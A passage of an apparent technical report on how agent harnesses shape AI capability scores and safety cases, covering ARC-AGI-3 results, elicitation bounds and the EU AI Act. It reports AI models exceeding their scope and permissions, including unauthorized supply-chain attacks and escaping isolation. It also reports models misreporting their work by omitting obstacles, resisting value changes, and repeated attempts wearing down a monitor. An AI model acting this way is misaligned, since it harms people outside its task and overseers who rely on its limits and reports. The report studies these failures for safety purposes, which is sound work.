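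Another comparison measured how much of the strategy came from the prompt. One version of the prompt gave Alpha an objective and a reason to hide the source of its trade. Another also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the preference for hiding the source by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the objective alone wasn't enough to produce the same behaviour.

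Another result suggests that the objective in a prompt can change a model's behaviour without the model pursuing that objective consistently. Telling Alpha to maximize returns made Gemma more inclined to hide the trade, by 12 points when hiding it protected the gains and by 3 points when hiding it lost them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. A model that was really maximizing returns should have become less inclined to hide the trade when doing so cost money. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs properly fell below his standard.

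Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to harnesses. If an agent stops persisting without its harness, or its objective changes without the prompts or checks, he attributes the objective to those outside sources. He adds that persistence without a harness proves nothing either, because a model keeps producing text until it generates an end-of-output token.

In his view, the agents' attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of malicious agency in the models. The task prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding system kept calling the models and storing their results. This accounts for the overall objective, but the models still had a large part in choosing the means, which included escaping the isolation the evaluators had intended.

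Removing the harness is a poor test of whether a model is goal-directed, because it also removes the model's ability to act. A person who stops building a house after losing their tools may still want the house. A more informative test is to change the prompt but keep the loop, tools and permissions. In the coding run, an experimenter could delete the developer's request and every trace of the repair, give the model an unrelated task and see whether it went back to fixing the original fault. If it did, the experimenter would still have to check that nothing in the repository had suggested the repair.

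There is already some evidence that models have goals that don't come from the prompt. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Greenblatt, Denison and colleagues found that models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values when no prompt had told them to. Shkolnikov would probably not count this as the model's own objective, because he considers training an outside source too. That standard is demanding, since genes and upbringing also shape human goals. For predicting what a model will do in a new harness, the origin of a goal matters less than whether a new prompt can replace it.

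## Which system a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, usually by counting how many of a fixed set of tasks it completes. When the system is an agent, the score B(M, H) measures the model M and the harness H together, but people often quote it as a fact about the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that readers use the same score to rank models, to track the field's progress and to choose what to deploy. They consider only the last use well defined, because the other two require separating the model's contribution from the harness's.

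Safety work adds another use. Before releasing a model, a developer may want to rule out that anyone could use it to do something dangerous. Since tracking progress is a comparison of older models with newer ones, this leaves three questions:

| Question | Harness the test needs | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Is model A better than model B? | The same harness for both | A laboratory choosing between two trained networks |
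| How well will this product work? | The harness the product ships with | A company thinking of buying a coding agent |
| Could anyone get this model to do X? | The best harness someone could build within a stated budget | A developer deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards |

Using the wrong harness can change an evaluation's result. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% under Claude Code. That gain is nearly twice the spread among the six models, so a table that mixed scores from the two harnesses could easily rank the models wrongly. But the standard harness's 45.9% would be a poor forecast for a company that plans to use Opus in Claude Code.

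A forecast also depends on how often the product has to succeed. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, as evidence that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less likely to complete it every time. They are also cautious about METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The test tasks are cleaner than much real work, and many uses need a success rate well above 50%, so a horizon of several hours doesn't mean the agent can safely be left alone for that long. Zhu and Cai also note that horizons have grown partly because systems adapt better to their mistakes. Some of that adaptation may come from the harness.

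### Ruling out a dangerous capability

The effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools and harness design, is called elicitation. It matters most for the third question, because people who want to misuse a model can build their own harness. Let 𝓗_b be the set of harnesses that someone could build and run within a budget b. The score that matters is then

B*(M, b) = max B(M, H), taken over all H in 𝓗_b.

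Model M's score with any one harness H within budget b can't exceed the best score it could reach within that budget, B(M, H) ≤ B*(M, b), so testing one harness gives only a lower bound on B*. A high score shows that the capability is there, but if the score is low, a better harness might still bring the capability out.

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it can complete 60% of a set of tasks. In the grid of three models and three harnesses described earlier, GPT-5.4 solved 55.0% of the tasks in the minimal harness, 58.5% in the improved one and 63.5% in the full one. A developer who evaluated the model without testing the full harness would have released it without the safeguards. The other two models also scored below 60% in the minimal harness and above it in the full one. The threshold is invented, and the tasks were ordinary software repair.

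Sampling error weakens the bound further. With a standard error of about 5 points on 100 tasks, the minimal harness result shows only that B* is at least about 47% on tasks of this kind, at 95% confidence. The full harness result raises that lower bound to about 56%, which still doesn't firmly place the model above the threshold.

Testing many harnesses and reporting the best score tends to overstate the success rate. If three harnesses all had a true success rate of 55% and their sampling errors were independent, the highest of the three measured scores would average about 59%. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on another.

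The budget needs to cover both building and running the harness, and even a search on a small budget can find large improvements. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that rewrites harnesses automatically and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. A developer who rules out a capability today is also predicting that no harness built while the model is in use will bring it out.

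Developers make such rulings. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Because OpenAI's customers can put Sol in their own harnesses, the reliability of the finding about Sol depends on how well OpenAI elicited Sol's capabilities. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and OpenAI found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. If a model holds back during a test, its score will be below B* even in the best harness.

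### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

A September 2026 result on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the same model's score can differ between two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so taking more actions to solve a game earns a lower score.

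ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, used games it doesn't publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
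| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best score in each harness and come from different effort settings. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with about $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes about the game and chooses which to carry forward. Astra's notes were terse, with entries such as a turn number, its position and the direction it was facing. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes a conversation that has grown too long. In the notation used earlier,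 the harnesses differ mostly in the context-building procedure C_h.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that this kind of memory matters. When GPT-5.6 Sol played in the official harness that July, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could read its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

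To recover from a wrong guess about a rule, a player has to notice that the guess failed and remember not to rely on it again. When the harness drops the reasoning, the model retains that lesson only if it wrote it down. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later supported the same conclusion.

ARC Prize didn't report the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction separately. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by 61.5 points. The handling of the long conversation may therefore account for much of the gain.

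ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because every model gets the same minimal interface. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve a game, and the model selects what to keep. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize gave OpenAI a similar answer in July, saying that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

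Astra's 62.7% is therefore the score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, since both come from the Standard harness. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. That comparison gives a gain of 92.1 points, rather than the like-for-like gain of 54.9.

The 99.9% figure is the better guide to how Astra will perform in an application that uses OpenAI's context features, at least on tasks like these games. Both figures are lower bounds on what Astra can do, so the higher one is more useful for judging whether a capability can be ruled out. Anyone who took 62.7% as Astra's maximum would have been 37 points too low on the day ARC Prize published that figure.

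One of ARC Prize's findings also applies to a particular pairing of model and harness. With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In the Standard harness at the same effort, it scored only 62.7%.

According to its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so readers can't estimate the sampling error from the table. Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which may reflect chance or something odd about that setting. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve published Astra runs cost more. Enforcing the cap might have changed the scores in both harnesses.

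### A neutral harness and a hand-built one

The Standard harness is the same for all models but may suit some better than others, and later results show how much this can matter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports Standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With provider adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably also with an adapter, since this is so far above its Standard score.

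If so, Fable leads in the Standard harness and Astra leads with the adapters. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that their order means little, whereas the Standard scores are far apart. The Standard harness therefore separates these models better, but partly because it tests how well each manages with notes alone. This evidence would give a developer whose application preserves reasoning little reason to prefer Fable.

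Outside builders can also go beyond what the provider offers. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source agent harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in its harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. This is the vendor's own claim, and the two scores probably come from different games, because ARC Prize keeps its test games private and a harness builder can practise on the public ones. But if the result holds up even roughly, the leaderboard score was far below what the model can do.

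A hand-built harness can also contain much of the solution. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The human builders had supplied a strategy that didn't transfer. ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses from its official leaderboard for this reason.

The maximum in B* needs a similar restriction. If the set 𝓗_b includes a harness that contains the answers, B* is 100% for every model, however weak. An evaluator can require builders to work without seeing the test tasks. This isn't quite enough for a dangerous capability, because a real expert could put dangerous knowledge into the harness. The evaluator would then have to compare what the expert can do with and without the model.

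### Disclosing, locking and varying the harness

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a Harness Card, which describes the harness in seven layers. The last column applies the card to the coding run used throughout this reference.

| Layer | What the card discloses | What a reader would learn about the coding run |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, step limits and task budgets | How many steps remained after the rollback |
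| Tools | Tool list, descriptions and form of error messages | Whether a failed test reports the value it expected |
| Context | Window size, compression and memory | Whether the first patch stays in the context |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, retry and escalation rules | That the harness resends a failed download |
| Observability | Logs and traces | Whether the timeout left a record |
| Verification | Validation, self-checks and anomaly detection | That a second agent reviews the patch |
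| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects and human approval | Whether the developer has to approve the patch |

The card would have prevented the mixed comparison of Astra and Sol, or at least made it easy to spot. It also takes little work to write, since the harness's developers already know what goes in it. But a card describes the harness's settings without showing how they affect the score. A reader who learns that the harness makes three attempts after a timeout still doesn't know whether any of the score depended on those attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a developer from picking the harness that gives the most convenient result. A developer who wanted to rule out a capability could test with a weak harness, describe it honestly and report a low score.

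To compare models, evaluators usually lock the harness, so that every model runs in the same one, as in ARC Prize's Standard condition or the scaffold used for SWE-bench Pro. The resulting ranking is sound for that harness but may not hold in another. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that its developers had tuned around one model and that gave a lower score with another. Locking such a harness would favor the model it was tuned around in every later comparison.

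A crossed design can test whether a ranking of models holds across harnesses. The smallest useful version runs two models in two harnesses on the same tasks, with the same stopping rules and grading. If model A beats model B in both, a buyer can be somewhat more confident that the choice of harness didn't decide the result. Crossed designs are expensive, though. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs, which tested one model in two harnesses without repeats, cost about $358,500 in total.

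None of these remedies turns the best score into an upper bound. A crossed design gives the maximum over the harnesses tried, which may be far below B*. Evaluators could add a safety margin by treating a model as capable once it comes within, say, 15 points of the threshold. That would have been enough in the grid of coding harnesses, where changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, but far too small on ARC-AGI-3. To estimate the margin, evaluators would have to compare earlier test scores with what people later achieved using the same models on similar tasks.

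### The objection that only the pair exists

Some people object to separating a model from its harness. The two only do work together, so asking how good the model is on its own may be like asking how fast an engine can drive without a car.

Zhang and colleagues accept this as a description of deployment, but reply that a benchmark used to rank models has to isolate the model's contribution, because that is what its readers want to know. An improvement from a better harness is real, but it doesn't show that one model is better than another.

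An engineer choosing between two models can run each in the same agent and keep everything else unchanged. This comparison doesn't require either model to run without a harness.

OpenAI's version of the objection is harder to answer. It trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a harness that discards the reasoning tests a setup its customers seldom use. OpenAI therefore recommends comparing models under settings that match real use. But if each provider supplies its own settings, the comparison covers both the model and the provider's software. Customers may want that comparison, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the trained networks. Publishing results under both conditions, as ARC Prize now does, seems better than choosing one.

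In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, harnesses other than the developer's own also matter, because anyone with access to the model may be able to build one. Testing the model only with the deployed harness would leave out the harnesses that a misuser would prefer.

### What an evaluation should record about recovery

A score and a Harness Card still don't show which component kept the agent going. An evaluation could record this for every error in a run:

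- what went wrong, and what would have happened without a repair
- which component detected it: the model, the harness, a tool, another agent or a person
- which component chose the response
- whether the agent still recovers from the same saved state in a different harness.

Suppose a coding agent completes 63 of 100 tasks, 45 without any errors and 18 after recovering from one. The recoveries happened in three ways: a retry rule worked in six tasks, the model chose a new patch after a failed test in eight, and a reviewing agent rejected a bad patch in four. If a company runs the agent without the reviewer, it could lose up to four successes, and the score could fall as low as 59.

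Rerunning those four tasks from the saved states gives a better estimate. If the model detects the bad patch by itself in half of the reruns, the expected loss is two tasks and the forecast is 61. With a 60% requirement, that result would change the company's decision.

Evaluators should keep the same record for failed runs, especially in a test meant to rule something out. If a run failed because nothing detected an error, adding a detector might rescue it. If the model received a clear error message, understood it and still couldn't find a repair, a better harness would help less. Two models with the same low score could therefore have quite different values of B*. Zhang and colleagues' recovery rate leaves out undetected errors, so it can't capture this difference.

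The model may have written the component that detects an error. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and execute code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, others to handle combat and patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. A log might list any mismatch as a tool's output, even though the model wrote that tool during the run. In a harness without code execution, the model would have had to make the comparison in its reasoning. The record should therefore include who wrote the detector and when.

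Evaluators also shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of its recoveries. In the assessment that thezvi quotes, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. The harness's log is a better source, but it can miss a repair inside a tool, such as a package installer's own retry.

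## Which system a safety case covers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a written argument of this kind to get from test scores to the conclusion that the release is safe enough. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries already use safety cases. It is usually clear which system a reactor's safety case covers, but it is less clear for an agent, because the developer may test the model in one harness and then sell access to customers who build their own harnesses.

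### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "the AI system cannot help a novice attack a power station". Evidence includes test results and expert opinion. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim, or several narrow claims to a broad one. The template also lists defeaters, which are ways the case could be wrong.

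Many arguments in a safety case use results from one setting as evidence about another. Nobody can test a model on a real power station, so the developer tests it on exercises and argues that a model that fails them would also fail in a real attack. The developer makes a similar inference, often without stating it, when it treats a result from one harness as if it held for all the others.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish several kinds of safety argument. Three of them cover quite different systems:

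- An inability argument claims that the AI system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. It has to hold for the model in every harness that someone could realistically build.
- A control argument claims that the AI system could not cause the harm given the existing safeguards. It covers the model in the deployed harness, with those safeguards running.
- A trustworthiness argument claims that the AI system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. It covers the model's behaviour in all the circumstances it will meet during deployment.

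For very advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues add an argument based on deference to AI advisers that have earned trust. They expect developers to rely first on inability arguments and move to the others as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same prediction, because an inability argument no longer works once a model can do the dangerous task. Anthropic has published hypothetical safety cases for this later stage, when a developer can no longer rule out a catastrophic capability.

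### What OpenAI now proposes

OpenAI published guidelines for training its most capable models on 29 September 2026. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that a case for an AI model can't yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They recommend checks on training data, stronger sandboxes, tamper-proof records of what agents did, and monitoring that can pause a run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

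By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now reviews the model and its safeguards together at the research, internal use and public release stages. During research it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. This is mostly a control argument about a configured system, so it gives little assurance about the same model on someone else's computer.

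A later OpenAI proposal starts from the model alone. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants companies to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, it is

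exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure is better.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture improvements from a harness, because adding retries, a memory or a reviewing agent leaves every token probability pᵢ unchanged. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore never trigger a new review when the harness improved, so the other evaluations would have to measure the change.

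### An inability argument, line by line

Goemans and colleagues apply their template to cyberattacks. The table simplifies the template's main steps, and the right-hand column shows where each step depends on a harness.

| What the developer argues | Where it depends on the harness |
|---|---|
| 1. Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | The form of release determines who can build a harness for it |
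| 2. The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The non-expert may use a harness that a more skilled person has published |
| 3. The model scores below the apprentice level on exercises in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities | The score belongs to the model and the test harness together |
| 4. The exercises and the pass mark are adequate | Tests on people can set the pass mark without a harness, but short exercises give an agent few errors to recover from |
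| 5. The evaluators tested the model in suitable ways | They choose whether a person questions the model or an agent works alone |
| 6. The evaluators brought out the model's full ability | No harness within the attacker's reach may do much better than theirs |
| 7. The model didn't deliberately underperform | This depends mainly on the weights, but the harness may contain clues that the run is a test |
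| 8. If a new kind of attack appears, the developer will notice it and revise the case or withdraw the model | The developer can't monitor or switch off a harness that runs on a private copy of the weights |

Line 6 depends most directly on the harness, because a single test gives only a lower bound on what the best harness could achieve. Under the template from Goemans and colleagues, a simple test may be enough for an unskilled attacker, but testing for a skilled one requires the best available tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Evaluators would keep improving these until further work brought little gain, and would watch public leaderboards for better techniques. Because some builders will keep their improvements secret, Goemans and colleagues also recommend setting the pass mark low enough to leave a margin.

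Clymer and colleagues also doubt that testers will find the best scaffold for any given task. They would require the developer to show either that future scaffolds will add little or that someone will monitor progress and reassess the model. They regard fine-tuning on examples of the task as the best current test of inability, because a model that still fails after such training probably lacks the skill. But fine-tuning changes only the weights, so even a thorough fine-tuning test doesn't show how much the model would gain from recovery code, such as code that gives it a saved copy of yesterday's files.

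Uncertainty also accumulates across the eight lines. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work assign probabilities. If a developer were 95% sure of each line, and the lines were independent, the chance that all eight held would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

### Adding retries, memory and a reviewer after the test

Suppose a developer's safety test gives a model an eight-step task, and the model passes if its chance of completing the task is no more than 30%. The model gets each step right with probability 0.7, and one failed step ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the task is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, so it passes.

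After the release, a customer adds three features to the harness:

- The retry rule gives the model one more attempt at a step when the harness detects a failure. Six of the steps produce an error message when they fail, and two fail silently.
- The reviewer detects the silent failures.
- The memory keeps a record of the failed attempt, which raises the chance of success on the second attempt from 0.7 to 0.85.

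| Added to the harness | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8% |
| Reviewer, memory or both, without retries | 5.8% |
| Retries | 27.8% |
| Retries and memory | 37.2% |
| Retries and reviewer | 47.0% |
| All three | 69.2% |

With retries alone, for example, the six steps with error messages each succeed with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, and the other two stay at 0.7. The probability that all eight succeed is 0.91⁶ × 0.7² = 27.8%.

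No feature crosses the limit on its own, so a customer who tested each one separately would find nothing wrong. The reviewer seems useless until it has retries to trigger. The weights are the same in every row, but line 3 of the safety case is no longer true of the system in use. Line 6 was false from the start if an attacker could have built the same harness.

The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that fails for lack of knowledge will often fail again. Some actions also can't be retried after a mistake, for instance when a wrong password locks the account. Adding components can also make an agent worse, as the safety reviewer did in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment. The developer therefore has to test combinations of features rather than assume that each feature has a fixed effect.

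Retries also weaken control arguments. Suppose a monitor blocks 98% of forbidden actions and the agent keeps trying. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the harness ends the run at the first block, that chance is 2%. A retry rule that treats "permission denied" like a network timeout would therefore make the safeguard less effective, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

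OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a version of this problem in a model the company had trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Tests before internal use had missed some of the failures, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs.

### Changes that should reopen the case

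A safety case should be reopened when a change could make one of its claims false. Inability and control arguments cover different systems, so the same change can affect one but not the other.

| Change after approval | Inability argument | Control argument |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Reopen | Reopen |
| The product gains recovery code no stronger than the code in the tests | Stands | Reopen, because the deployed system has changed |
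| The product gains recovery code stronger than any in the tests | Reopen | Reopen |
| An outsider publishes a much better harness | Reopen | Stands, unless users can run the model in it |
| The agent gains a new tool or permission | Reopen if the tests left it out | Reopen |
| The operator removes a safeguard | Stands | Reopen |
| The weights become public | Reopen, unless the tests allowed for many more builders and much more time | Fails for the public copies, which lack the controls |

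A developer can therefore avoid redoing its inability argument after every ordinary product update by testing with a stronger harness than it plans to ship. But the argument can still fail when the developer changes nothing, if someone else publishes a better way of running the model.

Existing proposals include parts of this table. Clymer and colleagues require that the inability persist throughout the deployment window, the period that the case covers, even if the systems learn or someone modifies them. They also want auditors who can revoke approval when new evidence undermines the case. Goemans and colleagues ask for written procedures for revising the case and for taking the model offline quickly. Neither procedure helps much once the weights are public, so a case for an open model has to account for developments further ahead.

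OpenAI's own rules now require it to revise its safety report on a model if further training changes the model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. For its most capable models, OpenAI also reconsiders the report at least every six months. Harnesses can change a lot in six months, and a developer can learn of a new integration only if the customer reports it or the developer's monitoring detects it. It would be better for the developer to rerun the tests whenever a new harness raises the scores of similar models by more than the margin left in the safety case.

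### Recovery that an operator can remove

The operator of an agent can read its retry rule, lower the number of attempts or delete the rule, and a reviewer can tell from the code what the rule will do after a timeout. Recovery in the model's weights is harder to inspect or change. In event 2 of the coding run, the model read a test failure and produced another patch, but nobody can find the few lines responsible for that. The operator can withhold the test output or end the run, but the model keeps the skill when it is moved to another harness.

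This makes recovery code attractive for a control argument. A company could allow three retries for downloads and none for payments, and show an auditor where the code sets those limits. Removing the code does little to support an inability argument, because anyone who obtains the weights can write another retry loop in an afternoon, and checkpoints take only somewhat longer. A customer who reaches the model through the developer's servers can do the same, although the developer can limit the number of calls or close the account.

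Training can also move recovery from the code into the weights, as Zhao and colleagues showed. The operator can then no longer remove it. The safety case needs to treat the result as a new model, even if the finished product behaves much as before.

Error recovery can be unsafe whether it happens in code or in the model, because the same persistence that completes a task can also carry the agent past its limits. Code that resends failed requests will resend harmful ones just as reliably. A model that finds a way around a missing package may also find a way around a missing permission, since it can treat both as obstacles to the result the user asked for. Safety depends on whether the system distinguishes obstacles it may get past from limits it has to respect, which a recovery rate doesn't measure.

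GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its scope. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this remains difficult. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing tasks but would sometimes continue without permission or use outside services when that could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. It was also less honest with users about what it had done.

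### A fault in the setup or a disposition of the model

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found its models had breached real systems during evaluations. The Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the evaluations had been misconfigured. Anthropic's explanation therefore places at least part of the cause in the evaluation setup, whereas OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra places it in the model.

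If the setup was at fault, the developer can repair it and recheck the control argument for that configuration. If the model itself tends to exceed its limits, the problem may recur in every harness, and the developer has to retrain the model or control it more tightly everywhere.

An incident can easily have causes in both the model and the system around it. Suppose the instructions describe every target as a simulation, but a gap in the network lets commands reach real machines. A model that attacks those machines may have followed its instructions. If it notices that the machines are real and carries on, the gap made the attack possible but doesn't explain why the model continued. To distinguish these cases, investigators would need logs that show what the model had learned about its targets before it acted.

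Four experiments would help to separate the causes:

- Repair the setup and run the same model again. If it works within the new limits, the setup was probably the main cause. If it starts looking for another way out, the model contributes too.
- Run different models in the faulty setup. Large differences between them can't come from the setup alone. Similar rates are harder to interpret, because the models may share a disposition that similar training produced.
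- State the limit clearly. An agent that stops may simply have lacked the information before, whereas one that acknowledges the limit and continues did not.
- Move the model to another harness, with different tools and prompts but the same limits. Behaviour that persists is more likely to come from the weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute has run tests resembling two of these on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, using simulated cybersecurity scenarios. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorized attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Astra sometimes continued after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of scope. In some runs it identified an action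 as out of scope in its reasoning but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or no rule expressly forbade it.

This is fairly strong evidence that the model contributed, because a missing instruction can't explain the runs in which the model had the instruction and recognized that it applied. But the institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the 29.2% doesn't predict how often the finished product would do the same. Astra may also have suspected that the targets were simulated, which could have made an attack seem harmless. A further test could vary how realistic the targets looked while keeping the instructions the same.

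OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion, if both models were tested in the same harness. OpenAI also hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by thezvi. This plan makes sense if the fault came from post-training. A later version that stays within its scope in an unchanged harness would be better evidence than the plan.

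In a safety case, records of attempts matter as much as records of breaches. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an incident whenever a model attempts a forbidden action, even if a safeguard stops it. If a sandbox blocks every attempt, the developer's log will contain no breaches, but the blocked attempts are evidence of what the model would do if the sandbox had a gap.

### Models, systems and responsibility in the EU AI Act

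The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system. Under the definition quoted in *Recital 100*, a general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and others can integrate it into a variety of systems or applications. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce its outputs. According to Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", and need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. Recitals explain how to read the law but don't create duties by themselves.

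In this report, "model" means the trained network, and the network with its harness is normally a system. The European Commission's help service for the Act similarly expects an agent to contain at least one general-purpose model and to count as an AI system, since it will usually have some form of interface. The service qualifies this with "typically" because the Act doesn't define an AI agent.

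The definition of a model still refers to what the model can do, so anyone who applies the definition has to choose a harness to test the model in.

According to Recital 97, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one. A company that trains better recovery into the weights may therefore have made a new model, while one that writes a retry loop around the old weights has made or changed a system.

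The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models still apply when a model is built into a product. If a developer sells a product that contains its own model, then under recital 97 the model also counts as being on the market, so the developer is responsible for both.

Responsibility is harder to assign when different companies supply the parts. In the eight-step example, one company might sell the model, another might sell the retry software, and a customer might add the reviewer. The dangerous capability appears only when the customer combines them. The model's provider can truthfully report that the model stayed below the limit in its tests, and the seller of the retry software can report a result of 27.8%.

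The provider of a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, can't rely on that report alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk assessments to the models OpenAI has released, and the requirement to revise a report after risky integrations also covers integrations that others build. But the provider may never see the customer's reviewer. The customer has the complete system and could test it, but may not know that an ordinary reliability feature is relevant to a safety case written by another company.

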